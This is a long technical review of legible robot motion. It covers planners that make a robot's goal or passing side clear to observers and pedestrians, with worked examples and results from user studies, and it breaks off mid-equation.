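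Faria and colleagues simulated pairs that had to collect six items of food together. Only the leader knew the order, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. On each of seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20 squares, they ran 250 simulations with a legible leader and 250 with a task-optimal one. Pairs with a legible leader finished at least as quickly. The follower was a program that used Bayesian inference, so the result shows that a clear leader can save a team time when its partner reasons roughly as the planner assumes.

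The intent doesn't have to be a destination. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, summarise earlier experiments in which an agent crosses tunnels with patches of several colours and tries to walk on its own colour. They add a term to the value of each action:

legible value = ordinary value + α × log P(true policy | state, action)

The agent then avoids patches that would suit an agent with a different colour. As α rises from 0 to 1, the legibility score increases from 0.30 to 0.48, while the chance of getting through without hitting an obstacle falls from 99% to 95%. Raising α to 5 adds only 0.03 to the score and lowers that chance to 87%.

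### When the observer sees only part of the route

All these models assume that the observer sees every step. Lepers and colleagues instead model an observer who receives only some observations and has to infer where the robot is as well as what it is doing. The robot knows what the observer has seen, so it can choose when and where to be visible. The model also allows the goal to change during the task, which would suit a robot that runs errands.

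In one maze, the robot has three possible goals, and the observer can see only a single row of cells. When the left goal is the true one, the robot goes to the leftmost visible cell instead of the nearest, because appearing in the nearest would make the middle goal seem slightly more likely. It then disappears and returns to the same cell several times before continuing to the goal. Disappearing is also informative, since a robot heading for another goal might have appeared in the next visible cell instead.

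This lowers the combined penalty for travel and unclear belief from 4.12 under the task-optimal policy to 3.59, while the travel part rises only from 0.13 to 0.15. A real person might well think a robot is stuck if it keeps reappearing in the same place. The legibility reward doesn't account for this, because the modelled observer considers only the three goals. Lepers and colleagues also tried a reward for explicable behaviour, which allows for the possibility that the robot is acting at random. The robot then went straight to a visible cell that suited all three goals, so it looked normal but revealed little about where it was going.

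Another maze has two routes to the true goal, and the longer one has more visible cells. The robot takes the short route if the observer always sees it in visible cells, but the long one if the observer notices it there only half the time, because the long route gives it more chances to be seen without having to wait.

### Clear plans from ordinary planners

The methods so far need special solvers. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) use an existing planner without modifying it. They posted the paper in October 2026, but the work is about five years older. Their own copy has the same results and lists web pages they consulted in August 2021.

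One planner works with any task written in PDDL, a standard language that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes. It generates 50, 100 or 200 different plans that reach the true goal. A separate program scores how clearly each plan reveals that goal, averaged over the plan's steps, then subtracts the plan's length multiplied by a weight γ. The robot carries out the plan with the highest final score.

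To score a plan, the program asks how well the actions so far fit each goal:

fit = cost of the best plan for the goal ÷ cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions

If the best plan takes 10 actions but the observed actions lengthen it to 12, the fit is 0.83. With the same two extra actions in a 50-action plan, the fit is 0.96. This kind of observer therefore penalises a detour less in a long task, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's observer, which uses the difference in cost, would penalise both detours equally.

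Persiani and Hellström tested ten problems in each of nine standard domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table gives some of the results for 200 plans and an observer who sees every action. A legibility of 2 means twice the score of the optimal plan, and a length of 2 means twice as many actions.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
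|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some tasks allow a clear plan that is only slightly longer, while others hardly allow a clear plan. In the blocks and logistics domains, the robot could repeat loops of actions to make its goal look more and more likely, much as the optimised reach swings further and further out without a trust region. The penalty on length limits this repetition, but with γ at 0.1 it also removes almost all of the gain in clarity.

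The method can only choose among the plans it has generated, so it may miss a clearer one. It also moves much of the original computation into scoring those plans. By the formula, scoring 200 plans of 15 actions each against four candidate goals requires solving up to 12,000 constrained planning problems.

### Learning clear motion from examples

Diffusion models avoid planning for every goal by learning what good motion looks like. During training, a program adds random noise to example trajectories, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To produce a new trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Extra inputs, such as the goal or the desired legibility, steer the result.

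The model in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses two networks. The first takes the start, the goal, a map of how strongly each position suggests that goal, and a legibility label from −1 to 1, and produces a rough path of eight points. The second turns that path into robot actions. The training paths are computer-generated curves with widely varied detours, so nobody has to demonstrate legible motion.

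The map replaces the observer's calculation with distance. Each goal gets a bell-shaped curve, and a position x supports a goal g according to

P(x | g) ∝ exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. For two goals at equal distances from the start, this agrees with the squared-speed formula at the moment when the remaining time equals σ². At other moments the two differ, because the map ignores timing. It also ignores where the movement began and always favours the nearest goal, so it has the same weakness as simply picking the object closest to the hand.

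In simulation, the model reached its target every time. At the highest legibility setting in a three-dimensional scene, it scored 3.88 for keeping away from the wrong block, compared with 3.05 for a diffusion model with no legibility input and 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser, an earlier model that always optimises for the clearest motion. This score measures geometry, so a very wide detour would score well even if it baffled the people watching.

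*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* adds two small networks to a diffusion model already trained on 200 simulated demonstrations. The networks learn to adjust the model's output while the model itself stays unchanged. One trains on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Both receive a summary of the goals' relative positions. The robot uses the ellipse test for ambiguity to choose between the networks, and it never calculates a belief.

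In ambiguous block-reaching scenes, the add-on raised the score for keeping away from the wrong block from 0.52 to 0.70 but lowered efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. Legibility Diffuser scored 0.89 for keeping away from the wrong block and 0.13 for efficiency, though the researchers had to rebuild it themselves because its official code wasn't available. In unambiguous scenes, the add-on raised efficiency from the base model's 0.65 to 0.80. The add-on is unlikely to produce motion more legible than its examples, but this probably also limits how strange the motion can become, without anyone having to set a trust region.

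The researchers also ran the method on a real arm, where each trajectory took about five seconds to generate. Neither paper tested whether people could read the motion.

### Showing a user what the robot has inferred

In shared control, the robot has no goal of its own, so legible motion shows the robot's estimate of what the user wants. Liu and colleagues make this fast enough for live use by scoring only the next action, 30 times a second, instead of planning a whole path.

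The robot blends its own action with the user's. The user's share starts at 60% and can fall to 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the target. In the simulation, a robot that was 80% confident and 450 pixels from the target would leave the user with 50%. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely, so a user who can see that the robot has identified the right target can stop steering.

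The simulation put two targets only 36 pixels apart on the far side of a workspace 800 pixels wide. Participants had to name the robot's guess and say whether it had understood them. They felt understood in 38% of trials with no legibility signal, 96% with a medium signal and 99% with a strong one. On average, they rated how intuitive the robot was at 3.90 out of ten with no signal, 6.70 with a medium signal and 8.35 with a strong one.

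On the real arm, the targets were two small boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible help raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25 and the collaboration rating from 5.28 to 8.17. Liu and colleagues didn't interrupt these trials with questions, for safety, so the evidence that people understood the real arm is indirect and comes from the ratings and the drop in steering effort.

Under the blending rule, the robot's share grows as it nears the target, so its signal is weakest at the beginning, when Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives clarity the most weight. Liu and colleagues argue that telling the targets apart matters most near the goal. But users could correct a wrong guess sooner if they learned of it earlier.

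### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Speed | Guarantee | Needed in advance | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer-aware MDP | Exact search can take over an hour | Best policy for the modelled observer, if an exact search finishes | A solution of the ordinary task for every goal | None |
| Ordinary planner | Many planning problems per decision | Best of the generated plans only | A description of the task in PDDL | None |
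| Diffusion model | About five seconds per motion in the 2026 version | None | Example trajectories | None |
| Shared control | 30 decisions a second | Considers only the next action | A list of possible targets | 20 in simulation, 15 with a real arm |

The guarantee for the observer-aware MDP applies only to the modelled observer. Most of these simulations evaluated the motion using the same assumptions as the planner, or a similar geometric score. High scores therefore show that the optimisation worked, but people might judge the same motion differently.

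The shared control work uses one of the simplest observer models here and has the only direct evidence from people, which suggests that a rough model can be enough when there are only two targets. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it would still work on a cluttered table or with one target directly behind another. In those cases, the next action alone may not distinguish the targets, and a robot might need to plan several steps ahead to make its guess clear.

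## What if the observer sees or expects something the robot did not assume?

The basic observer model makes four assumptions about the person watching, and any of them can be wrong.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The observer sees the whole motion | The observer sits to one side, faces the other way or has something blocking the view |
| The observer considers the same goals as the robot | The observer thinks the arm may be going for an object that isn't on the robot's list |
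| The robot knows what the observer counts as efficient | The observer expects HERB to swing wide, as some people did in the interviews |
| The observer applies Bayes' rule to the path so far | The observer goes by where the robot is facing, or isn't paying full attention |

Suppose the two-cup scene also has a milk jug at (3, 4), to the right of both cups. The robot has no use for the jug and leaves it out of the calculation, but the person watching doesn't know that. The robot calculates that bending its path through (1, 1) raises the probability of the right-hand cup from 58% to 77%. If the observer initially considers the jug as likely a target as either cup, the same formula gives the right-hand cup 39% on the straight path and 33% on the bent one. The bend makes the jug the most likely target, at 57%.

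Dragan and Srinivasa note that what people think a robot can do affects which goals they attribute to it. Someone who doubts that the gripper could lift a jug would be less misled. The formula can represent this through the starting probabilities, but the robot needs accurate values for them.

### Seeing the motion from one side

The basic model gives the observer the hand's exact position in space, while a real person sees the scene from a particular place. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, convert each point of the path into a point in the observer's view, as a camera would, and do the same for the goals. They then measure cost in this flat picture:

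C_view(path) = C(path as it appears in the picture)

The inference formula, the legibility score and the gradient ascent stay the same.

Suppose someone sits to the left of the two cups and looks across the tabletop from 22 degrees above it. The sideways distance between the cups is now mostly depth, so in this observer's view it shrinks to about 37% of its true length, and the further cup appears slightly higher than the nearer one. The table compares three reaches for the right-hand cup when the hand is one unit forward. The cost is again twice the path length, measured in the observer's view and ignoring perspective. The lifted path passes 0.7 units above (0.25, 1), which makes it as long as the bent one.

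| Probability of the right-hand cup | Seen from above | Seen from the left | Seen from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| Path bent sideways through (1, 1) | 77% | 55% | 55% |
| Lifted path | 58% | 59% | 43% |

The bend is clear from above but almost disappears from the side, and it would disappear completely for someone whose eyes were level with the table. Lifting the hand works better for the person on the left, because the right-hand cup is further away and so looks higher. Nikolaidis and colleagues' optimiser found the same solution for a side view, exaggerating the motion upwards instead of sideways.

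Objects can also hide part of the motion. While the hand is behind a cereal box, the modelled observer knows where it disappeared and how long ago, and spreads probability over the places it could have reached since. Once the hand reappears, the formula no longer depends on its hidden path, so exaggerating the motion out of sight does not make it more legible. With a fixed limit on the trajectory's total cost, the optimiser can keep the hidden stretch fairly direct and make the hand swing wider where the observer can see it.

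Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both ideas online, using motions of equal duration and cost. They stopped each video at three points and asked viewers to name the goal and rate their confidence. In the occlusion test, 94 people watched a dot cross a hidden area with a small window in it. The new planner sent the dot past the window, while the planner that assumed a full view did not. The route past the window scored higher. As the model predicts, its advantage was largest at the second stop and almost gone at the third, when the dot was back in view.

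The planner that allowed for the viewpoint also did better in a side-view test with 196 people, but scores for both motions fell near the end. By then the dot was coming down towards its goal, and several viewers thought it was changing goals.

With a simulated seven-jointed arm, people named the right goal only 44% of the time when the motion suited their viewpoint and 20% when it assumed a full view. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other scenes, random guesses would be right half the time. So even the better motion was hard to read, and the other probably misled people. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest the robot may also need to move its head and torso.

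These viewers watched flat screens, which suits a model that treats the view as a flat picture. A person in the room has two eyes and can lean to one side, so the model may overstate how much they miss. But the effect of viewing angle on legibility doesn't depend on one planner. It also appeared in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), where people guessed the goals of robot motions that no legibility planner had produced.

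### Keeping the robot in view

A robot crossing a room may be outside a person's field of view for much of its route. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, weight each moment of the path by how visible the robot is:

visibility = 1 − angle ÷ 60°, or zero if this is negative

Visibility depends on the robot's angle from the direction the person is facing. A robot straight ahead counts fully, one 30 degrees to the side counts half, and one more than 60 degrees to the side doesn't count. The score multiplies the probability of the true goal by this visibility and averages the result. It drops the extra weight on early motion because an early signal is useless to someone who can't see it.

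In an online test of paths planned for a viewer's seat, 300 people watched a simulated robot waiter from five seats at one table. They moved a slider to show whether they thought it was coming to their table or another one. When it was coming to their table, people in the seat with the worst view could see it 25% of the time on the standard legible path and 43% of the time on the path planned for their seat. With paths planned for their seat, viewers with poor views were right without wavering for a longer stretch at the end. These paths didn't help viewers in the two seats with the best views of a robot approaching the table.

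The new paths also caused more moments of confusion, when a viewer who had formed an opinion became unsure again. When the robot was coming to the viewer's own table, these moments became more common in three of the five seats. In one of those seats, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.81 per video. In another, many of the moments followed a sharp turn, even though the formula gave the correct table a high probability throughout.

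People's comments suggest why. When asked how they had worked out the destination, 158 mentioned the direction of movement and 92 mentioned the robot's eyes or where it was looking. Only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables, which is closer to what the formula uses. Taylor and colleagues propose a model based on the robot's heading. People who go by heading may still be reasoning in line with Bayes' rule, but using evidence the formula leaves out.

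### Several people watching at once

If two people sit on opposite sides of the two-cup scene, the lifted path suits only one of them. The person on the left gives the right-hand cup a 59% probability, while the person on the right gives it 43% and so thinks the arm is probably going for the other cup. The right-hand cup is nearer to the second person and looks lower, so a rising hand seems to be heading away from it.

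Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect with people. When the robot was going to the other table, paths planned for one seat were often less clear from the other seats. The angle between two seats didn't predict how much clarity was lost. When two neighbours sat equally far from the person the path was planned for, the one who could see more of the room consistently did better. A planner therefore needs to know what each person can see, not just where people are sitting relative to one another.

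Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a visible region and a weight, then look for the path with the highest total:

total = sum over observers of (weight × legibility of the part that this observer sees)

A negative weight means the robot should hide its intent from that observer. A path that never enters an observer's region scores zero for that observer, so the planner has a reason to route the robot through the regions of people it should inform.

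Adding up observers' legibility scores can favour one person at another's expense. Suppose one path scores 0.9 and 0.4 for two observers, and another scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights, the planner picks the first because its total is higher. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues summarise an earlier method by Faria and colleagues that also optimises for the whole group. Taylor and colleagues warn that simple addition can neglect people with poor views, but that favouring the worst-placed person can make the path less clear to everyone else. Someone has to decide whose understanding matters most, which in a restaurant might be the diner whose food is arriving.

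### Learning what people expect

If a robot doesn't know what people count as efficient, it can ask them to demonstrate the motion they would expect. Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, then looks for a cost function under which the demonstrated motions have the lowest cost. Checking each candidate requires planning with it, which is impractical for an arm with many joints.

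Dragan therefore adapts the demonstrated path directly. If the target has moved, the program shifts the end of the path to the new place and spreads the correction back along the rest. A rule for measuring the distance between two paths determines how the correction spreads, and the robot can learn this rule from a few examples. Dragan tested the method on nine expert demonstrations of HERB pointing at places on a board, using up to six for training and three for testing. Overall, paths adapted with the learned rule were closer to the test demonstrations than paths adapted with a standard rule.

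This helps a robot move predictably, but it doesn't supply the cost function that the legibility formula needs. It also depends on good demonstrations, which novices find hard to give.

*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains a neural network to predict which goal people will guess from a robot's path. The network scores each point of the path by its position relative to a goal, and the program adds up the scores for each goal and turns the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match how often people named each goal, so nobody has to write down what counts as efficient. In the simulated tests, however, the training labels came from existing hand-made formulas instead of people. The network imitated those formulas closely, even in scenes with new numbers and arrangements of goals, but the tests don't show that it predicts people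 better than the formulas do.

### Teaching people what to expect

The opposite remedy is to leave the robot's cost function alone and let people get used to how the robot moves. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed 25 people online 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after training, participants imagined a reach and picked, from three videos, the one they had expected. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It was highest, at 84%, for situations that had appeared in the training, and didn't improve for bottle positions that hadn't.

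The researchers then changed the cost function so that the arm moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of how people reach. Accuracy with this unnatural motion started at 34%, about chance, and rose only to 48%. When the more natural motion was one of the choices, people still chose it 48% of the time after training, and chose the motion they had just been taught 43% of the time.

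Groups that saw 21 or 29 training examples did no better than those that saw 13, and accuracy was lowest with 29. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It describes the training as partly repetition and argues that people also need contrasting examples of what a robot would not do. Dragan and Srinivasa tested only whether people could recognise the expected motion, so their results don't show whether training also helps people infer a goal sooner.

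Familiarity may also lead people to stand too close to the robot. In a further test, 16 people stood beside the real robot, as close as they could while feeling sure that the arm wouldn't hit them. After training, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average. This put the average close to the true safe distance, but eight of the 16 stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages this overconfidence. The increase in people standing too close was only borderline significant, so this remains a possibility worth testing.

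### Can a wrong observer model be worse than none?

The clearest evidence that a wrong assumption about the observer can make motion less legible comes from a simulation by Yammanuru and colleagues, in which the observer could see only part of the robot's route. A straight path, which ignores the observer, had a legibility score of 0.440. The path optimised for an observer with a full view scored only 0.333, because it curved away from the area the real observer could see. The path planned for the correct view scored 0.452, so the gain from a correct model was much smaller than the loss from a wrong one. These scores come from one layout, and a formula stood in for a human observer.

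The experiments with people give less direct evidence. Nikolaidis and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues compared one legible planner with another, so their results show that a better model of what the observer sees can help, but not whether a plain efficient path would have worked better than a legible path based on the wrong model. The bottle experiment, in which exaggeration alone did harm, doesn't settle this either, because its detours didn't come from an observer model.

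A robot that is unsure what its observer sees or expects can at least check a detour against several possible observers before using it. In the viewpoint table, the sideways bend is clearer than the straight path from all three positions, while the lifted path helps the person on the left and misleads the person on the right. The sideways bend is therefore safer if the robot doesn't know where the person is sitting, unless there may also be a jug at (3, 4), in which case the straight path is safer.

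## What should motion reveal to a person who is walking past the robot?

The diners who watched a simulated robot waiter could sit still and guess where it was going. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway has to read its motion while getting past it, and each step they take can change what the robot does next. Knowing that the robot is going to the far end of the hallway doesn't help them decide whether to step left or right.

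*Social Momentum* (2018), a planning framework for robots among pedestrians, is designed to show how the robot will avoid a collision rather than where it will end up. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) fits the side on which the robot passes into the older definitions of legible and predictable motion by allowing goal regions to change during the encounter. An arm reaching for the right-hand cup should keep making that goal clear, but a robot that has begun to move right in a hallway may do better to switch sides if the other person takes that side first.

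### One planner with five kinds of intent

Goyal and colleagues compared motion that reveals the robot's destination with motion that reveals which side it will pass on. Their MPC planner samples 250 possible motions for the next three seconds, assumes that the pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction, and looks for the lowest combined task and legibility cost. The legibility cost falls as the modelled pedestrian becomes more certain of the robot's true intent, and the first planning step counts ten times as much as the last. The planner replans twenty times a second. At the robot's top speed of 0.33 metres per second, it plans only about a metre ahead.

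The pedestrian's confidence depends on the inattention parameter λ, which divides the costs in the inference formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot could be heading for either of two points, both four metres ahead, one half a metre to the left of the centre line and the other half a metre to the right, and that the cost is the distance still to go. If the robot has moved 0.3 metres to the right, a pedestrian with λ = 0.05 is 82% sure that it will keep to that side. With λ = 0.1, that confidence falls to 68%, and the robot would have to move about 0.6 metres to restore it to 82%. With λ = 0.2, it would have to move more than 1.2 metres, which is impossible in a hallway two metres wide, so walls limit how far a robot can exaggerate its motion for someone who isn't paying attention.

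The five versions of the planner differ in what they treat as the robot's intent:

- The version with no legibility sets the legibility cost to zero.
- The destination version treats the two ends of the hallway as the possible intents and rewards motion that suits the end the robot is heading for.
- The fixed-side version places artificial goals to the left and right of the hallway's end. It picks a side at random and keeps to it throughout the encounter.
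- The adaptive-side version uses the same artificial goals, but infers from the pedestrian's path which side they are likelier to take and signals the other one.
- The social momentum version strengthens whichever passing direction is already emerging from the two agents' movements.

Social momentum uses angular momentum, which in physics measures how strongly objects are turning about a point. If two people walk straight at each other, the line joining them doesn't turn, and the pair's angular momentum is zero. If each keeps to their own right, the line swings anticlockwise as they pass, and if each keeps left, it swings clockwise. The sign therefore gives the passing side, and the size indicates how clear that side is. For two equal masses, the size is proportional to

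closing speed × predicted gap

where the predicted gap is how close their centres would come if both kept their present speed and direction. Suppose a person walking at 1.1 metres per second and a robot moving at 0.33 are due to pass 0.4 metres apart. The product is about 0.57. If the robot edges over until the predicted gap is 0.8 metres, the product doubles. The planner rewards this as long as the passing direction stays the same, so a pedestrian's small step to one side leads the robot to move to the other. This version rewards angular momentum instead of the pedestrian's belief, so it doesn't use λ.

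### What happened in the hallway

For the first study, Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. The 45 participants played factory inspectors who put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. The robot, supposedly there to record the colours, always travelled in the opposite direction. People set off when a gong sounded, so that they met the robot head-on, six times under each version.

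Viewers of a recorded reach can stop the video and name the goal. Someone walking past a robot can't easily do that, so the researchers used the recorded movements to calculate the predicted gap at each moment. They counted a conflict as resolved once this gap rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there, and measured how long before the closest encounter this happened.

| Version | Time before closest encounter (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
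|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

At the pair's usual speeds, 1.63 seconds means they had settled how to pass when they were still about 2.3 metres apart. With no legibility term, they settled it at about 0.4 metres, and with the destination version, they were practically side by side before they settled it.

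The destination version probably did badly because its legibility term rewards heading straight for the end of the hallway, which pulls the robot back towards the middle when it should be moving aside. Participants thought this version was more likely to bump into them than either the adaptive-side version or social momentum. They also found it more mentally and physically demanding. Some said it "ignored my location".

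Despite these differences, people gave all five versions similar ratings when asked how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. The wording may explain this, since the question seems to ask about the destination, which was obvious every time. Still, the study did not directly measure what people believed about the passing side. The researchers added the timing analysis after seeing the null result in the ratings, so it is exploratory.

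### Clarity or courtesy?

The timing measure can also improve without the pedestrian understanding the robot. The predicted gap depends on both agents, so it widens when the robot moves aside early, even if the pedestrian notices nothing. Social momentum has an extra advantage on this measure because rewarding angular momentum is close to rewarding the predicted gap itself. The researchers also tuned each version separately, and social momentum made the widest and earliest sideways moves, so its lead over the adaptive-side version might come partly from the tuning.

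The robot's share of the avoidance is a measure adapted from Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*. It starts from the size of the conflict:

conflict = 1 − predicted gap ÷ combined radius, or zero if this is negative

Suppose the robot and the pedestrian have a combined radius of 0.8 metres and are due to pass with their centres 0.2 metres apart. The conflict is 0.75. If the robot turns and widens the predicted gap to 0.4 metres, it removes 0.25 of the conflict. If the pedestrian then widens the gap to 0.8 metres, they remove the remaining 0.5, so the robot's share is a third. When both move at once, the method separates their contributions by calculating what the conflict would have been if one of them had kept its previous velocity.

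By this measure, pedestrians did most of the avoiding under every version, from 77% with social momentum to 91% with the destination version. The robot's low speed may be part of the reason. Probst and colleagues simulated one agent overtaking another. Both used the same avoidance method, but the faster one accounted for 64% of the avoiding because it moved and turned more quickly.

The versions that resolved conflicts early also did more of the avoiding, so people may have rated social momentum and the adaptive-side version highly because the robot got out of the way, not because its motion was clear. Participants praised the adaptive-side version for "giving me space". *Look Further* (2026) describes an earlier web survey in which people watched clips of robots passing someone and rated the robots that stopped as the most polite and trustworthy. A robot that stops leaves the pedestrian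 to choose a side, so it can earn good ratings without signalling which side it will take.

The fixed-side version helps to separate clarity from courtesy, because the robot chose its side without regard to what the pedestrian wanted. People in this hallway had a usual side, and 69% of all encounters ended on it. The figure was 81% with the destination version and 76% with no legibility term, since the pedestrian in effect chose the side in both, but only about half with the fixed-side version. Conflicts with the fixed-side version still ended almost a second earlier than with no legibility term, and people changed speed less abruptly. The robot can't have achieved this by choosing the socially expected side.

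The robot still moved over, however, and did 18% of the avoiding, compared with 14% for the version with no legibility. Random assignment therefore rules out courtesy in the robot's choice of side, but not in its making room. A cleaner experiment might compare two robots that give up the same amount of room, one early and one late, and stop some encounters halfway to ask people which side they expect the robot to take.

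The fixed-side and adaptive-side versions resolved conflicts about equally early and did about the same share of the avoiding, but people found the adaptive version more competent and less uncomfortable. One participant complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". Early commitment seems to be enough to make passing smoother, but people's opinion of the robot seems to depend more on whether it responds to them.

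People walking smoothly isn't always a sign of a considerate robot either. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build towers of blocks, two at a time, while a robot crossed their 3.5-by-3.5-metre workspace. By the same measure, people changed speed least abruptly around a version of the robot that didn't perceive them at all, which some participants said "seemed more predictable". But people were less comfortable with it than with a version that used a learned model to predict their movements. They may have walked smoothly because they could count on the robot never to give way.

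### When the pedestrian is distracted

In the second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 new participants do the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They compared social momentum, the adaptive-side version and the version with no legibility. The distraction had some effect. People walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11 and reported about twice as much mental demand as in the first study. It was probably mild, though, since 91% answered every question correctly and the robot was slow enough that they didn't worry much about a collision.

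| Version | Time before closest encounter (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 2.35 | 24% |
| Adaptive side | 1.78 | 23% |
| No legibility | 0.81 | 20% |

People changed speed less abruptly next to the social momentum robot than next to the one with no legibility term. Their speed changes were also less abrupt on average next to the adaptive-side version, but that difference wasn't significant. Participants' ratings of the three versions didn't differ significantly. Their ratings of competence and discomfort also varied less than in the first study, perhaps because people with something else to do judged any robot that didn't hit them to be good enough.

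The researchers had expected legibility to help more when people were distracted, but found no evidence of this on any measure. Legibility seemed to make walking smoother, especially for people who walked faster, though the test of whether this pattern depended on distraction wasn't significant.

Conflicts ended earlier than in the first study under all three versions, including the one that signalled nothing. Different people took part in the two studies, so this does not show that distraction improves coordination. The robot made more abrupt adjustments and did more of the avoiding, especially with no legibility term, where its share rose from 14% to 20%. It may have been compensating for people who were slower to react.

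The study varied how distracted people were, but Goyal and colleagues didn't examine the effect of different values of the inattention parameter λ or how a robot could estimate λ during an encounter. They leave both questions to later work. The clearest benefit under distraction came from social momentum, which doesn't use λ.

### Sharing the work of avoidance

If making room is part of what people value, a designer must decide how much room the robot should make. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, add two simple devices to an ordinary planner, and neither needs a model of the pedestrian's beliefs.

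The first is a weighting that increases the penalties for later steps. The robot plans 2.5 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, and each step counts 5% more than the one before. Turning at the end of the plan is therefore penalised more than three times as heavily as turning now. If the robot has to turn, it does so early, which also gives the pedestrian earlier notice.

The second device is an inconvenience budget, a limit on how much worse the robot's plan may be than the one it would follow if nobody were there:

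(cost of the plan − cost of the ideal plan) ÷ cost of the ideal plan ≤ 0.2

If the ideal plan has a cost of 10, the robot may accept a plan that costs up to 12. This limit resembles the trust region for reaching arms, but it protects the robot's progress instead of limiting how strange the motion looks. It should prevent both wild swerves and the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot yields so much that it stops making progress. The planner recalculates the ideal plan from the robot's current position at every step, so the limit applies to each new plan, not the whole encounter.

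In simulation, a robot and a virtual person approached each other almost head-on. A program that also tried to avoid collisions controlled the person. One standard method, which treats people as repelling forces, moved the robot aside so late and so slowly that the person had to swerve. Another froze the robot. A third planner anticipated the person's reactions but had no markup or budget, and the person swayed from side to side before passing. With both the markup and the budget, the robot and the person shared the job of avoiding a collision more evenly and stayed at least a metre apart. In a separate test a human steered the virtual person, but Geldenbott and Leung report only that the planner ran fast enough to keep up.

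Real people may be less cooperative. In the block-building study, Stratton and colleagues used a related measure of responsibility and found that the robot did more to avoid people than they did to avoid it. In Michigan, the average score for people was slightly below zero, so they tended to make a predicted collision more direct. In Toulouse, it was slightly above zero. The researchers suspect the robot's size mattered, because the Michigan robot weighed about 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot about 227. The two sites also differed in other ways, so this is a guess.

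This seems to conflict with the hallway study, where people did most of the avoiding, but the scores aren't directly comparable and the tasks differed. In a narrow hallway someone has to make room, whereas people building towers in Michigan often ignored the robot and reached around it to place a block.

The inconvenience budget can become a safety problem if a pedestrian won't give way. The budget is a firm limit, but losing clearance only incurs a penalty, so when the planner can't satisfy both, it reduces clearance. Geldenbott and Leung note that designers could add a separate safety filter.

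An equal split isn't always right. If a robot comes up behind someone who can't see it, the robot should do all the avoiding, and Probst and colleagues stress that their measure can't show whether a robot behaved well without such context. Making room for one person can also cause trouble for another. In one of their simulations, a robot steered between two people walking towards it. To avoid the first, it turned towards the second and caused 56% of the build-up of that second conflict. When it went round both people on the first person's side, it never came into conflict with the second.

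### Breaking a deadlock

Two people who meet in a hallway sometimes step the same way, then both step back, and end up facing each other again. A robot that waits for the pedestrian to show a preference can get stuck like this if the pedestrian is also waiting. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a rule that makes the robot commit to a side even when it has no reason to prefer one. The rule describes the robot's leaning by a number z, positive for left and negative for right:

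rate of change of z = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × h + b)

Here h is the pedestrian's heading relative to the robot, and b is any built-in preference for a side. The function tanh maps its input to between −1 and 1, so the leaning can't grow without limit. The constant d makes the leaning fade, while α sets how strongly the robot's leaning reinforces itself and γ sets how strongly the pedestrian's heading reinforces it. The researchers call u attention, and it rises as the pedestrian gets closer.

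If the pedestrian walks straight at the robot and the robot has no preference, h and b are both zero. For a small leaning, the rule is then approximately

rate of change of z = (α × u − d) × z

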